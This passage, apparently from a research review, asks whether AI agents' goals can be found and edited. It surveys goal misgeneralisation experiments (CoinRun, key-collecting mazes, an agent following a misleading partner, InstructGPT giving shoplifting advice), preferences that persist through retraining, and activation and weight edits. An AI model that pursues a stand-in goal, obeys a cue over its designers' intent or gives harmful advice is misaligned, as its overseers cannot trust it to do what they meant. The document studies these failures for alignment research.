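Planning works out a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning works out the goal from a policy and a world model. Richens and colleagues cover the remaining case, in which a tester who knows the policy and the goal works out the world model. In their proof, the goal is always the instruction the tester has just given the agent.

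A robot that likes keys can meet the theorem's conditions as well as any other. It makes the correct first turn, then detours to collect every key on its way to the door. Since "eventually" sets no deadline, it still counts as optimal, provided that it can collect the keys without using the door. The tester would extract the same probabilities from it as from a robot with no interest in keys. To find out what an agent wants, a tester has to vary the environment rather than the goal. Richens and colleagues note that inverse reinforcement learning can fully determine a reward only by observing the best policy in several environments, just as their own method needs several goals. Placing the battery-limited robot between shelf 41 and a box of keys was a test of this kind, because it changed the surroundings and kept the order the same.

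Richens and colleagues say plainly that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Wentworth's proposal requires a planner that can be given the new goal. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth (2022) set out what a proof of this would have to establish. The search process would have to be a nearly isolated part of the system, exchanging almost nothing with the rest except goals and plans. The world model would have to be another such part, which the search can query. He gives "no credit" to theorems that establish only how a system behaves, and he rules out proofs that assume an environment without hidden states. The theorem of Richens and colleagues, which appeared later, meets neither condition, and its extensions meet only the one about hidden states.

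One of the replies to that essay describes an agent that never stores a world model. It starts with a rough plan and repeatedly generates candidate models of the world, scores each by how well it fits the evidence, and adjusts the plan towards what would work in the better-fitting ones. Eventually it should settle on the same plan as an agent that modeled the world first and then planned. Someone reading its code would have trouble telling which part was knowledge and which was planning. This agent needs more computation than one that separates the two, and its inventor thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version has to separate them. Zhu describes a more practical way to combine them, using a single network that predicts missing parts of a sequence as both world model and policy.

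The theorem still gives some support to plans to edit agents' goals. As Richens and colleagues point out, an accurate world model is enough in principle to work out a good policy for any well-defined goal, without further experience. So if a general agent's goal could be replaced, the agent would not have to learn about the world again. This holds only for goals that can be stated in terms of the states the model covers. In the example, the tester chose states that concerned doors and aisles. An agent that predicts doors perfectly may have no usable representation of what the clerks intend.

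### One goal, many implementations

Even if an agent plans with a world model, its goal may have no standard form. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that goals are multiply realisable, meaning that systems pursuing the same goal can implement it in very different ways. A single system may also contain several mechanisms for one goal. The robot might pursue keys because of both a value that its route-finder uses and a separate reflex that turns its wheels when it sees metal on the floor. An engineer who found the value and set it to zero would see fewer detours and might wrongly conclude that she had removed the goal entirely.

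In the paper, Rajcic and Søgaard support the argument with a small experiment. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups, but each drew its points from different distributions. They then trained another classifier, called a probe, to identify which task a network had learned from its raw weights. Simple and more complex probes both did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, and that most problems allow so many ways to implement a goal that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable.

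That conclusion goes well beyond the experiment. Sorting points is a goal only in a weak sense, since the networks had no surroundings to act on and nothing to plan. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their probes may have been unsuited to the job. Raw weights are also hard to read, because reordering a network's hidden neurons, along with their connections, can produce a very different list of weights that computes the same thing. Running each network on both sets of points would probably have identified its task at once, so the weights may well have contained the information in a form the probes couldn't use.

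The experiment's probes looked for a code common to hundreds of separately trained networks, which goal editing doesn't strictly need. An editor works with one network, and she can run it, change its inputs and watch its activations respond. The result is some evidence against a universal detector that reads goals directly from the weights of any system, but little evidence about whether she can find a goal in the network she has.

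Two of the paper's other points are more troublesome for someone who wants to edit an agent's goals. A goal may depend partly on the outside world, as with a mouse that reliably finds cheese but represents only "something yellow". An editor who looked inside the mouse for a representation of cheese wouldn't find one, and editing "yellow" might affect much else. The paper also cites El-Gaby and colleagues, who found that cells in mouse brains tracked how far the animal had got through a task. On Rajcic and Søgaard's reading, a mouse can use that record of progress to reach various outcomes without representing any particular one as its goal. A network organised like that could be very easy to retask and still have no stored goal for an editor to overwrite.

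### Whether the shortcuts survive a change of goal

The theorem of Richens and colleagues concerns what an agent knows and doesn't account for how much computation the agent needs to use that knowledge. The rules of chess fully describe what each move does to the board, but nobody plays well by knowing only the rules. Any planner that has to act in reasonable time needs shortcuts, and Shah and Wentworth disagreed about whether shortcuts learned for one goal would help with another.

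In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Shah pointed out that a system that can perform 10¹⁵ calculations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, and pick the best, but then the quality of its choice depends mostly on whatever proposed those candidates. Suppose the robot's weights propose ten routes to every shelf, and all ten run past keys. An engineer who changes how the robot scores routes will get the least bad of the ten, which still runs past keys.

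A*, for example, ranks partial routes by the distance driven so far plus h, its estimate of the distance left. To send it somewhere else, an engineer has to change both the destination and h. Shah argued that a good h is very specific to its setting and goal. If a system only ever searches for one thing, he asked, why wouldn't training fill it with shortcuts that work only for that thing?

Wentworth replied that a planner can generate its own h by relaxing the problem, which means dropping most of its constraints. Straight-line distance does this for the drive to Seattle. If the robot ignores the racks, h is 10 metres for a shelf 6 metres east and 8 metres north, and 5 metres for one 3 metres east and 4 metres north. The same formula works for every shelf because the target is one of its inputs.

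The alternative to the straight-line formula is a table of the true driving distance from every position to shelf 17. With that table, A* would follow the best route without exploring any dead ends, which the formula can't guarantee. But the table is useless for shelf 41. Training on shelf 17 alone would favour the table, as Shah feared, whereas training on a thousand shelves would favour the formula, because a thousand tables take up a lot of space. The shortcuts an agent has therefore depend largely on how much its goals varied in training.

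In *What's General-Purpose Search*, Wentworth still expects many shortcuts to be general because, he argues, an environment imposes the same constraints on almost everything anyone tries to do in it, and the same few tend to be the tightest. The shopper with a full week would also do well to find a free hour first for a workout or a trip to the cinema. Leon Lang, summarising the essay in a comment, took this to hold "at least for similar types of goals", such as reaching one city or another. Lang also thought that "relax the problem" hides some of the difficulty, because an agent needs a good sense of how problems are structured before it can tell which constraints to drop.

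The Stockfish example changes the goal to one of a different type. Taken literally, it is a poor example, because a chess player starts with eight pawns and can never gain any, so the most it ever has is always eight. A better version would ask the program to keep as many pawns as possible until move 40. The program could still use its knowledge of the rules and its search, and relaxing the problem would provide a crude heuristic, such as considering only the opponent's next capture. It would presumably do passably, but far worse than a program trained for this goal.

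The commenter who proposed the example expected gaps of that kind to be enormous, like the gap between shuffling a list at random until it happens to be in order and using a proper sorting method. On this view, an AI that already had the concept of human values would still have to learn how to estimate the long-run effects of its actions on them, and would lose out to unedited rivals in the meantime. The participant arguing the other side expected little competition, because researchers with tools good enough to retarget one AI could probably retarget all the AIs that mattered, so inefficient pursuit of human values would be good enough. By then, the two disagreed mainly about how much competition there would be.

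Retasking results support Wentworth's view when the new goal is of the same type as the old ones and the environment is unchanged. Meta Motivo's results suggest that much of what it had learned about moving a body was useful for goals it hadn't practised. But its designers varied its goals throughout training, and its failures on poses unlike its recordings are the kind Shah would expect. Because it doesn't search when it acts, it gives only indirect evidence about a planner's shortcuts.

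Reinforcement learning offers little evidence either way about changes to a different type of goal. The best evidence still comes from people. Benito's record suggests that people can come up with new shortcuts as they go, but he was decent at his jobs rather than expert, and his employers asked for things that people commonly want.

Editing a general agent's top-level goal would probably fall somewhere between these cases. The agent would still set itself familiar subgoals, such as getting to aisle 6 or finding a phone number, and its shortcuts for those should still work. It would do worse at deciding which subgoals serve the new goal, because it would have no practice at that.

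Nathan Helm-Burger suggested, in a comment on Wentworth's second essay, that tests of generality should check whether an agent can produce new shortcuts when it needs them or only reuses a few it has already found. A retasking test that counts successes can't distinguish the two. A tester would learn more by giving the agent a type of goal not included in its training and measuring how much longer it takes to find a plan.

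## Whether goals learned in training survive a change of task

An agent can carry preferences as well as shortcuts from its old tasks into a new one. The warehouse robot that swerves towards keys is hypothetical, but real agents have behaved much like it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on simple video games in which pursuing a stand-in for the goal earned about as much reward as pursuing the goal, then changed the games so that the stand-in no longer matched the goal.

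### Skilled pursuit of the wrong thing

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which it runs through a level, past enemies and obstacles, to a coin worth a reward of 10. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It still dodged the enemies, so it had kept its skills. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, but in every training level it would have received the same reward if its goal had been to move right.

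In one maze game, agents earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth picking up. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless, but the agents still went out of their way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

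In a third game, the agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They took the gem in 89% of 102 trials. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same preference in smaller mazes with no dead ends. The training reward did not favour either choice, so the preference for colour came from how these networks learn.

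Another CoinRun test provides evidence against the idea that an agent contains a single goal. The training method uses an actor, which picks the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall where the level ended, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, the actor kept going right, away from the spot the critic valued most, all 114 times the agent got there. The two parts had learned different proxies for the coin. Correcting only the critic's values would not have changed the trained agent's behaviour, because the actor alone chooses the moves.

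To distinguish this kind of failure from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path: that it was pursuing some reward, and that it was following a fixed rule with no goal. They count a case as goal misgeneralisation if the path is more probable under the first explanation but the agent earns little of the intended reward. In a small grid, their test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old position was goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for an agent that had memorised its moves and got lost when its starting point changed. The test uses only behaviour, so it can show that an agent acts on an unintended goal but not that the goal is stored in a distinct part of the network.

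### An agent that followed its partner

Rohin Shah, who doubted that Wentworth's plan would suit real systems, also co-wrote *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which collects further examples of goal misgeneralisation. One of them involves something close to a goal input.

An agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game. It earned a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one, and it could see its past reward. During training, a partner that knew the order sometimes moved with it. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner left. Shah and colleagues then paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this partner too, despite repeated penalties, and scored far worse than an agent moving at random.

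The retasking worked. The partner's path specified a new order, and the agent carried it out competently with its weights fixed. But its designers wanted it to visit the spheres that gave reward, and training had taught it something closer to "follow the partner". This gives sceptics a strong example of an agent that accepts new goals easily while its underlying motivation is wrong. It is also a warning about plans that rely on obedience, since an agent can learn to obey a signal that its designers meant only as a hint.

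Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. They gave it ten worked examples of simple sums, each with two unknowns that it had to ask the user about. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was, although the prompt told it to give the answer once it knew every value. Unlike the coin-runner's habit, which was in its weights, this one came from the examples in the prompt, so a different prompt would remove it.

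A third example, from the language model InstructGPT, is doubtful. It gave detailed advice on shoplifting, perhaps because training had taught it to be informative even when that was harmful. But its trainers had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so the reward itself may have favoured the advice. Shah and colleagues also point out that they designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

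### Training on one goal and then another

The experiments so far changed the environment after training ended. Brown and Young asked what happens to an agent's preferences when training switches to a new goal. That situation is closer to retraining an agent to fix it.

Agents in small mazes earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 for each step that did not reach it. The goal was one of 12 objects, made from three colours and four shapes. Twelve agents trained on a single goal for three million steps. Copies of each then trained for another three million steps on one of eight goals, which gave 96 agents with two stages of training and 108 agents in the main analysis. A further 190 agents trained with a second, worthless object in the maze during at least some of their training.

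Brown and Young then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair, and recorded which object it reached first. The pairs included a colour and two shapes that had never marked a goal.

To check for consistency, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(agent picks A over B) = σ(score(A) − score(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

This is a strong assumption. If an agent picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the scores in each pair differ by 1, which implies that it picks A over C 88% of the time. Even so, scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, averaged over all the agents and excluding near-ties.

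The scores also showed that shape usually influenced the agents more than colour. Langosco and colleagues found the reverse with the gem and the line, so a general rule about which stand-in a network will learn seems unlikely. Crosses attracted the agents most of all the features, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, attracted them least.

Preferences learned in the first stage of training persisted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, and had also developed a preference for crosses. To test whether this was general, Brown and Young compared agents whose training differed only in one feature of the first goal. Agents whose first goal had the feature valued it much more at the end of training, even though their second goal lacked it.

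When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new one. Agents trained first on a red object of another shape and then on a red cross preferred red more strongly than before, but had a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained on the red cross from the start. Reversing the two stages could therefore produce an agent with quite different preferences. When the goals had no feature in common, the order made little difference.

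### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values. The model then simulates training by raising the values of the goal's features in each stage until the object's value is high enough for the agent to pursue it reliably.

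A simplified version shows how old preferences persist. Suppose every feature starts at 0, all features are equally easy to learn, and training stops when the goal object is worth 1. If the goal is worth v at the start of a stage, training adds (1 − v)/2 to each of its two features.

| Value after both stages | Blue diamond, then red cross | Red diamond, then red cross | Red cross, then red diamond |
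|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Blue | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Diamond | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Cross | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the first case, the second stage doesn't change the values of blue and diamond, so the agent values a blue diamond as much as the red cross. In the second case, the red cross is already worth 0.5 before the agent is trained on it, because the agent already values red. Training adds the remaining 0.5, split equally between red and cross. The agent ends up valuing a red diamond at 1.25 and the red cross, its current goal, at 1. The third case uses the same two goals in the opposite order, and the agent ends up valuing crosses twice as much as diamonds.

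The full model also allows for some features being easier to learn than others, and for training on one feature to raise or lower the value of another. Brown and Young fitted a single set of 57 settings to all 298 agents and measured how far the predicted choices were from the real ones, with 0 meaning a perfect match. They also fitted the settings only to agents with one stage of training and used them to predict the choices of agents with two.

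| Method of prediction | Error, fitted to all agents | Error on two-stage agents, fitted to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Same model, ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Same model, using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Treating every outcome as equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The lowest possible error for any method that gives each object a score is 0.092, and reaching it takes 7,152 scores fitted to the agents' choices. The model achieves much of this accuracy from a description of the training alone. Leaving out the first stage makes the model much worse, so an agent's earlier goals matter a great deal, while leaving out the order makes it only slightly worse. Brown and Young take this to mean that the effects of order are real but account for little of the variation, and that their model may not capture them fully.

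The result means that retraining an agent on a new goal adds to its old preferences and does not simply replace them. Nothing in the second stage trained away the liking for diamonds, because its mazes contained no diamonds to waste time on. This agrees with the model's equations, in which training lowers the value of a second object's features when that object is present, and lowers it more the more often the agent goes to the object. To retrain the robot out of its liking for keys, an engineer would therefore need keys on the floor during retraining and a penalty for stopping to collect them.

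The agent's reward on its new task would not necessarily reveal the problem. Most of the two-stage agents did worse when the goal changed but recovered quickly, and some showed no drop at all because the new goal had a feature they already liked.

These agents had no goal input, so the experiment bears on learned motivation. It leaves open whether an agent that could be told "go to the red cross" would then ignore the diamonds. It also doesn't show that the preferences are goals in Abel and Ho's sense, because Brown and Young did not run a devaluation test. The ten numbers summarise the agents' choices, not locations in the network. Locating the preferences requires examining the network's internals, as Mini and colleagues did with a cheese-seeking maze network. Brown and Young used one network design, one training algorithm and one run per agent. They chose the problem because developers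 also train language models in several stages, but the evidence on leftover tendencies in those models is separate.

### Training that shows up the wrong goal

Adding variety to the training environment often reduces goal misgeneralisation. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, agents were much more likely to go for the coin. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it, in games of 25 steps. It learned to collect protective shields, and in longer games it kept collecting them after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on games of 100 steps, which included stretches without monsters, stopped collecting shields once the monsters were gone.

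Variety in training helps only if some situations call for different behaviour under the intended goal than under the stand-in. CoinRun's levels varied a great deal in layout, and the agents still learned to move right. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that if two goals call for the same best behaviour in every training situation but very different behaviour elsewhere, a training method with no preference among the best-performing agents may produce one that pursues the wrong goal. More training of the same kind can't rule this out. Something else has to favour the right goal, such as different training situations or a bias in how the network learns.

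Situations that reveal a wrong goal may be too rare to affect ordinary training, which maximises average reward. Suppose the coin is away from the end in one level out of 100. An agent that always runs to the end and misses the coin in that level averages 9.9 out of 10, and training may never close that small gap. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose training on regret instead, which is the best reward anyone could get in a level minus the reward the agent gets. The running agent has a regret of 0 in 99 levels and 10 in the other one. In minimax-regret training, an adversary looks for the levels where the agent's regret is highest and has the agent practise on those, so the adversary would keep choosing the level where the agent misses the coin.

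Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two results about idealised versions of these methods, with rewards from 0 to 1. If training accepts any agent whose average reward is within ε of the best, and revealing levels make up at most a share ε of the training mix, then training may accept an agent that fully pursues the wrong goal. Under minimax regret, an agent within ε of the best is also within ε of the best possible reward after deployment, whatever the mix of levels there.

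The experiments used three small maze games and varied the share of revealing levels from none to 10%. In two of the games, a version of keys and chests and one where a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies in one corner, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until revealing levels made up about 10% of the mix. In the third, about 1% was enough. With 1% revealing levels, every regret-based method already produced mice that looked for the cheese. The strongest method worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

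The strongest method calculated the best possible reward in each level exactly, which is feasible in a small maze but would not be in real projects. A more realistic version used the highest reward that the agent had earned in that level. In keys and chests, this version did worse than ordinary training. The levels that could expose a wrong goal had only three chests among ten keys, so the agent rarely earned a high score there, its estimated regret was small, and the adversary chose other levels.

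All of these methods also need the revealing levels to be reachable. If the training mix contains none, the adversary can find them only if its random edits to other levels can create them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the unusual levels, where designers are most likely to have made a mistake. The minimax regret results are therefore good evidence that better training can prevent many leftover goals, but they are less reassuring about agents in open-ended settings, where nobody can list the situations that matter or score them reliably.

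### Whether varying the orders does the same job

Training an agent on many goal inputs also adds variety, which rules out some stand-in goals. If the warehouse robot always goes to one place, as the coin-runner did, it fails in most runs once its orders cover forty shelves.

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows that robot arms that follow written instructions can use an instruction and still not do what it says. The paper studied two such systems, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, after fine-tuning on demonstrations. They can succeed at more than 90% of the tasks they have practised. But when π0.5 was asked to put a plate on a cabinet, rather than the bowl used in training, it could still pick up the bowl and place it neatly.

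Chen and colleagues changed the instruction or the scene in 381 trials with π0.5, choosing changes likely to cause problems. The arm carried out the original task, another task from its training or a mixture in 69% of trials. It did what was asked, or nearly, in 27%, and behaved incoherently in 4%. GR00T-N1.7 repeated trained behaviour about as often, in 73% of trials, but did what was asked, or nearly, in 14%. Both systems responded to what their cameras showed. In nine trials, the researchers swapped two objects and then shifted them, and each time π0.5 tracked the object now in the old target's place, not the one the instruction named.

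They attribute this to the same problem as in CoinRun. Each instruction came with a narrow set of movements, so "play the routine that goes with this sentence" and "find the named object and move it" fitted the demonstrations equally well. Adding more of the original demonstrations did not close the gap. Performance improved when they added demonstrations in which the same instruction called for a different movement because the scene had changed, and trained on each pair together. With objects in swapped positions, π0.5's average success rate rose from 36% to 59%. On a real arm, success with objects in new positions rose from 3 out of 40 trials to 35 out of 40, with the same number of demonstrations.

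The arm must also be able to see which movement the scene requires. When Chen and colleagues mirrored one set of scenes from front to back, the mirrored scenes looked too much like the originals, and success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) describes a related failure, in which robots repeat well-practised behaviour and pick up objects they often saw in training, whatever the instruction. The paper's remedy is to run a second copy of the controller without the instruction and amplify the difference between the two outputs, which gives the instruction more influence. This improved π0.5's task success by only 3.6% without extra training, and by 8.5% with a separately trained second controller.

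These robot arms learned by copying demonstrations, without a reward, so their familiar routines may be habits rather than goals. The failures still show that an agent with a goal input can fall back on what it learned in training. Training has to vary the surroundings along with the instructions, so that following the instruction and repeating a routine lead to different results.

Even that might not stop the robot from collecting keys. While the cages were locked, keys helped with every order, so an agent could have practised on all forty shelves without any reason to stop collecting them. Training would also need runs with the cages open, where each detour for a key wastes time. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger studied a simple environment where, as with the robot, the input could specify some goals but not others. Their agents generally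 pursued a mixture of the possible goals, often for no reason the researchers could identify. The researchers suggest that subtle features of the environment can act as a goal input that nobody designed.

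## Whether a goal can be found inside a network and changed

Brown and Young's ten numbers predict an agent's preferences, but editing its goals requires finding the part of the network that produces those preferences. Several researchers have looked for that part in small game-playing agents, and one group has edited the activations of flying robots. These researchers sent agents to new places and switched them between tasks they already knew, but had less success weakening an unwanted preference.

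### One activation in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network from Langosco and colleagues' work on goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks to find a piece of cheese in a maze, varying the size of the top-right corner in which the cheese could appear. Mini and colleagues chose the network trained with the cheese always in the top-right five-by-five block of squares. It has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights. Its only input was a picture of the maze, and it received a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese. It was trained on 100,000 mazes for 200 million steps.

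When the cheese can be anywhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes goes to the old corner. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two places split at some square, and the agent reached the cheese in 71% of them. Three distances predicted its choice 82% of the time: the distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the cheese to the split, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The straight-line distance to the split improved the prediction even after they accounted for the number of steps. This is odd for an agent that plans, since only the steps affect how long the trip takes. Mini and colleagues concluded that seeing cheese nearby prompts the agent to pursue it.

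They then looked inside a layer about halfway through the network. It holds 128 grids of 16 by 16 activations, called channels, and positions in each grid correspond to positions in the maze. Inspecting the channels by eye, they found 11 whose positive values were at the cheese's position. To test this, they ran the network on one maze while overwriting those 11 channels with values recorded in another. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the agent's preferred move where the routes split changed in 11% of 200 cases, compared with 40% when the cheese was in different places. The channels therefore carry mainly the cheese's position, but also some other information. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes steering a language model towards a chosen sub-goal by copying activations between runs in a similar way.

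In one of the 11 channels, Mini and colleagues set a single activation, out of 32,768 in the layer, to +5.5. The agent then often ignored the real cheese and walked to the place in the maze that matched that activation. A blog post on the work, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, describes this as "locally retargeting the search", though the paper does not show that the network runs a search.

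Mini and colleagues measured success by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the shortest path to a target, which gives a typical probability per step. In 13×13 mazes with the cheese removed, the average over all target squares was 0.647 with the single edit and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the 11 channels. Even if each of ten steps had a probability of 0.65, the agent would walk straight to the target only a little over 1% of the time, though it might still get there after a wrong turn.

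After the edit, the agent also reached target squares less often the further they lay from its usual path, which runs from the bottom left to the top-right corner. The edit still improved the odds at every distance. Moving the actual cheese steered the agent better than any edit did, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese, but Mini and colleagues did not find them.

### What the maze edits left in place

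The maze agent has no separate goal input like a warehouse robot's, but the cheese in the picture serves a similar purpose, and the 11 channels carry its position. Writing a false position into them is like changing the robot's shelf coordinates, except that the change is made halfway through the network. The agent goes somewhere new, often outside the corner where it found cheese in training, so in that sense the edit changes its goal. But the edit doesn't change how strongly the agent is drawn to the marked position or to the corner, so the agent sometimes ignores the false cheese just as it ignored the real cheese.

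A second set of edits comes closer to changing those pulls. Mini and colleagues recorded the layer's activations in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it, and called the difference the cheese vector. They made a corner vector the same way, using a maze that had a reachable square in the extreme top right and the same maze without one. They then added each vector to the layer's activations, or subtracted it from them, while the agent ran.

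| Edit | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Much less likely to go for the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | No change |
| Add the corner vector | More likely to head for the corner |
| Subtract the corner vector | No less likely to head for the corner |

Langosco and colleagues had rewarded this agent for reaching cheese, and its attraction to the corner was a mistake. Repairing the agent would mean strengthening its attraction to cheese and weakening its attraction to the corner, but neither edit had any effect. The two edits that worked, weakening the attraction to cheese and strengthening the attraction to the corner, made the agent worse at what it was trained to do. Mini and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and another way of making the vectors might do better. Of these experiments, this failed attempt came closest to removing a leftover goal.

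Subtracting the cheese vector may not have changed how much the agent likes cheese either. In many mazes, the edited agent behaved exactly as it did when the experimenters deleted the cheese from the picture. The vector also worked in a second maze only if the cheese there was within about two squares of its position in the first. Mini and colleagues suggest that the edit stops the network from registering cheese at that spot. Hiding the keys from the warehouse robot would also end its detours, but it would still like keys when somebody uncovered them.

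An agent with several targets gave a similar result. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes a small network trained on the game Heist, in which the agent collects a blue key, a green key and a red key, in that order, to reach a gem. The experimenter put each of the four objects in its own arm of a cross-shaped maze with no locks, so the agent could go straight to any of them. Without edits, the agent went for the blue key 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer sent it to the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time. The agent could still navigate, although at the largest shifts it more often collected nothing.

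According to the thesis, strongly negative activations mark places the agent has yet to visit, and they rise towards zero as it collects each object. Raising every activation makes the layer look as it does later in the game, when the blue key is gone. On that account, the edit changes the network's record of its progress, which resembles the cells that track progress in a mouse's brain, but not its order of preference. The author warns that the shift may not work through the network's normal mechanism, and that it is hard to predict which target a given shift will produce. All the targets were objects the agent had learned to collect.

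### Copying an objective from one network to another

The most direct test of the plan to "retarget the search" is *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?*, which reports preliminary research. Its author trained a transformer with about 5 million weights for a billion steps on Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The agent earned rewards for a long list of achievements, many of which depend on others. For example, making a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood. The author chose Craftax because it seemed likely to encourage long-range planning that someone could redirect toward different goals by editing the network.

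The first approach was to find the agent's current goal in its activations. Linear probes were trained on the activations to predict the next achievement the agent would complete, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with. They were accurate, but probes given only the raw observation were just as accurate, because a player's surroundings and inventory usually make the next sensible move obvious. The probes on the activations therefore found no extra information about these goals. Steering the agent with the probes' directions did not make it pursue other goals.

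This is weaker evidence against stored goals than it first appears. If the observation nearly determines what the agent will do next, a probe can do little better than a prediction from the observation alone, even if the agent does store a goal. A fairer test would use situations in which two agents with different goals see the same thing and act differently. The failure of steering is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on that comparison, but it applies only to the directions these probes found.

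The second approach changed the agent's weights. The author trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps each, giving each copy a new reward, such as one for only killing cows or only making torches, and a penalty for changing the weights. The author then copied only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. If four weights went from (0.5, −1.2, 0.3, 2.0) to (0.5, −0.7, 0.31, 2.02), copying the single most-changed weight would give (0.5, −0.7, 0.3, 2.0).

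Copying 500 to 50,000 weights (0.01% to 1% of the total) from the retrained copy into the original agent was enough for it to do as well on the new reward as the retrained copy. The author tried 12 rewards, covering hunting, crafting, mining, and placing stone on water or lava. When the author repeated the retraining for one reward with five random seeds, many of the same weights changed most each time, which would be very unlikely by chance. Hunting zombies and hunting skeletons also shared many weights. When the author copied in the weights for two rewards, the agent generally pursued both.

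This is the strongest evidence in these studies that a small, fairly separate part of a network can determine what an agent pursues. The author concludes more cautiously that the agent has partly retargetable reflexes tied to particular goals, but no retargetable long-range reasoning. Retraining it to gather coal may have only strengthened existing habits, such as walking up to coal whenever it is in view. The author calls the results inconclusive on whether these weights evaluate goals at all.

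The goals were also limited to 12 things the agent already had reason to do in the ordinary game, and the author found no common set of goal weights that could be used to give it any other goal. The author suggests that this may matter less for agents built on language models, which could have picked up goals about almost anything from their training text.

The method also requires training on the new goal. To find the cow-hunting weights, the author first had to reward an agent for killing cows. Copying only the most-changed weights is neater than ordinary retraining because it leaves the rest of the network untouched, but it needs the same reward. Wentworth's plan is attractive because researchers would write in a goal that they can't turn into a reward, such as "what the clerks intend".

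Another researcher hoping to test Wentworth's plan set out to go further and edit an agent towards an objective it had never trained on. The agent moved around a 4×4 grid holding a blue key, a purple key and a key of some other colour. In the first phase of training, which lasted 15 rounds, it earned nearly 1 for picking up the purple key and 0.1 for any other. The blue key was the valuable one for the next 15 rounds, and the two kept alternating. The agent's input did not show which colour was currently worth more. In each of ten runs, after a slower start, it learned to score between about 0.9 and 0.95 by the end of most phases, although a single phase was too short to learn the game from scratch.

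The researcher inferred that the network kept most of its skills through each switch and changed only a small part that represented the current objective. The plan was to find that part and edit its weights so that the agent collected, say, yellow keys. If that failed, the researcher would splice the "goal" part of a blue-seeking version of the network into a purple-seeking version. The write-up ends with the training results and reports neither edit. Those results fit a small, replaceable goal, but they fit other explanations equally well. Nobody measured how many weights changed at each switch. The agent's score also fell after each switch and recovered through further learning, so the agent was quickly retrained rather than retasked.

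### A planner with only one thing to plan for

Neither the maze network nor the Craftax agent clearly plans, but researchers have found planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. The network, of a type called DRC, learned from reward alone, without a built-in world model or search procedure. It passes each observation through its layers three times before every move.

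Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a plan in the network's activations that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. The agent sometimes paced in circles at the start of a level, which gave it extra time to compute before pushing a box.

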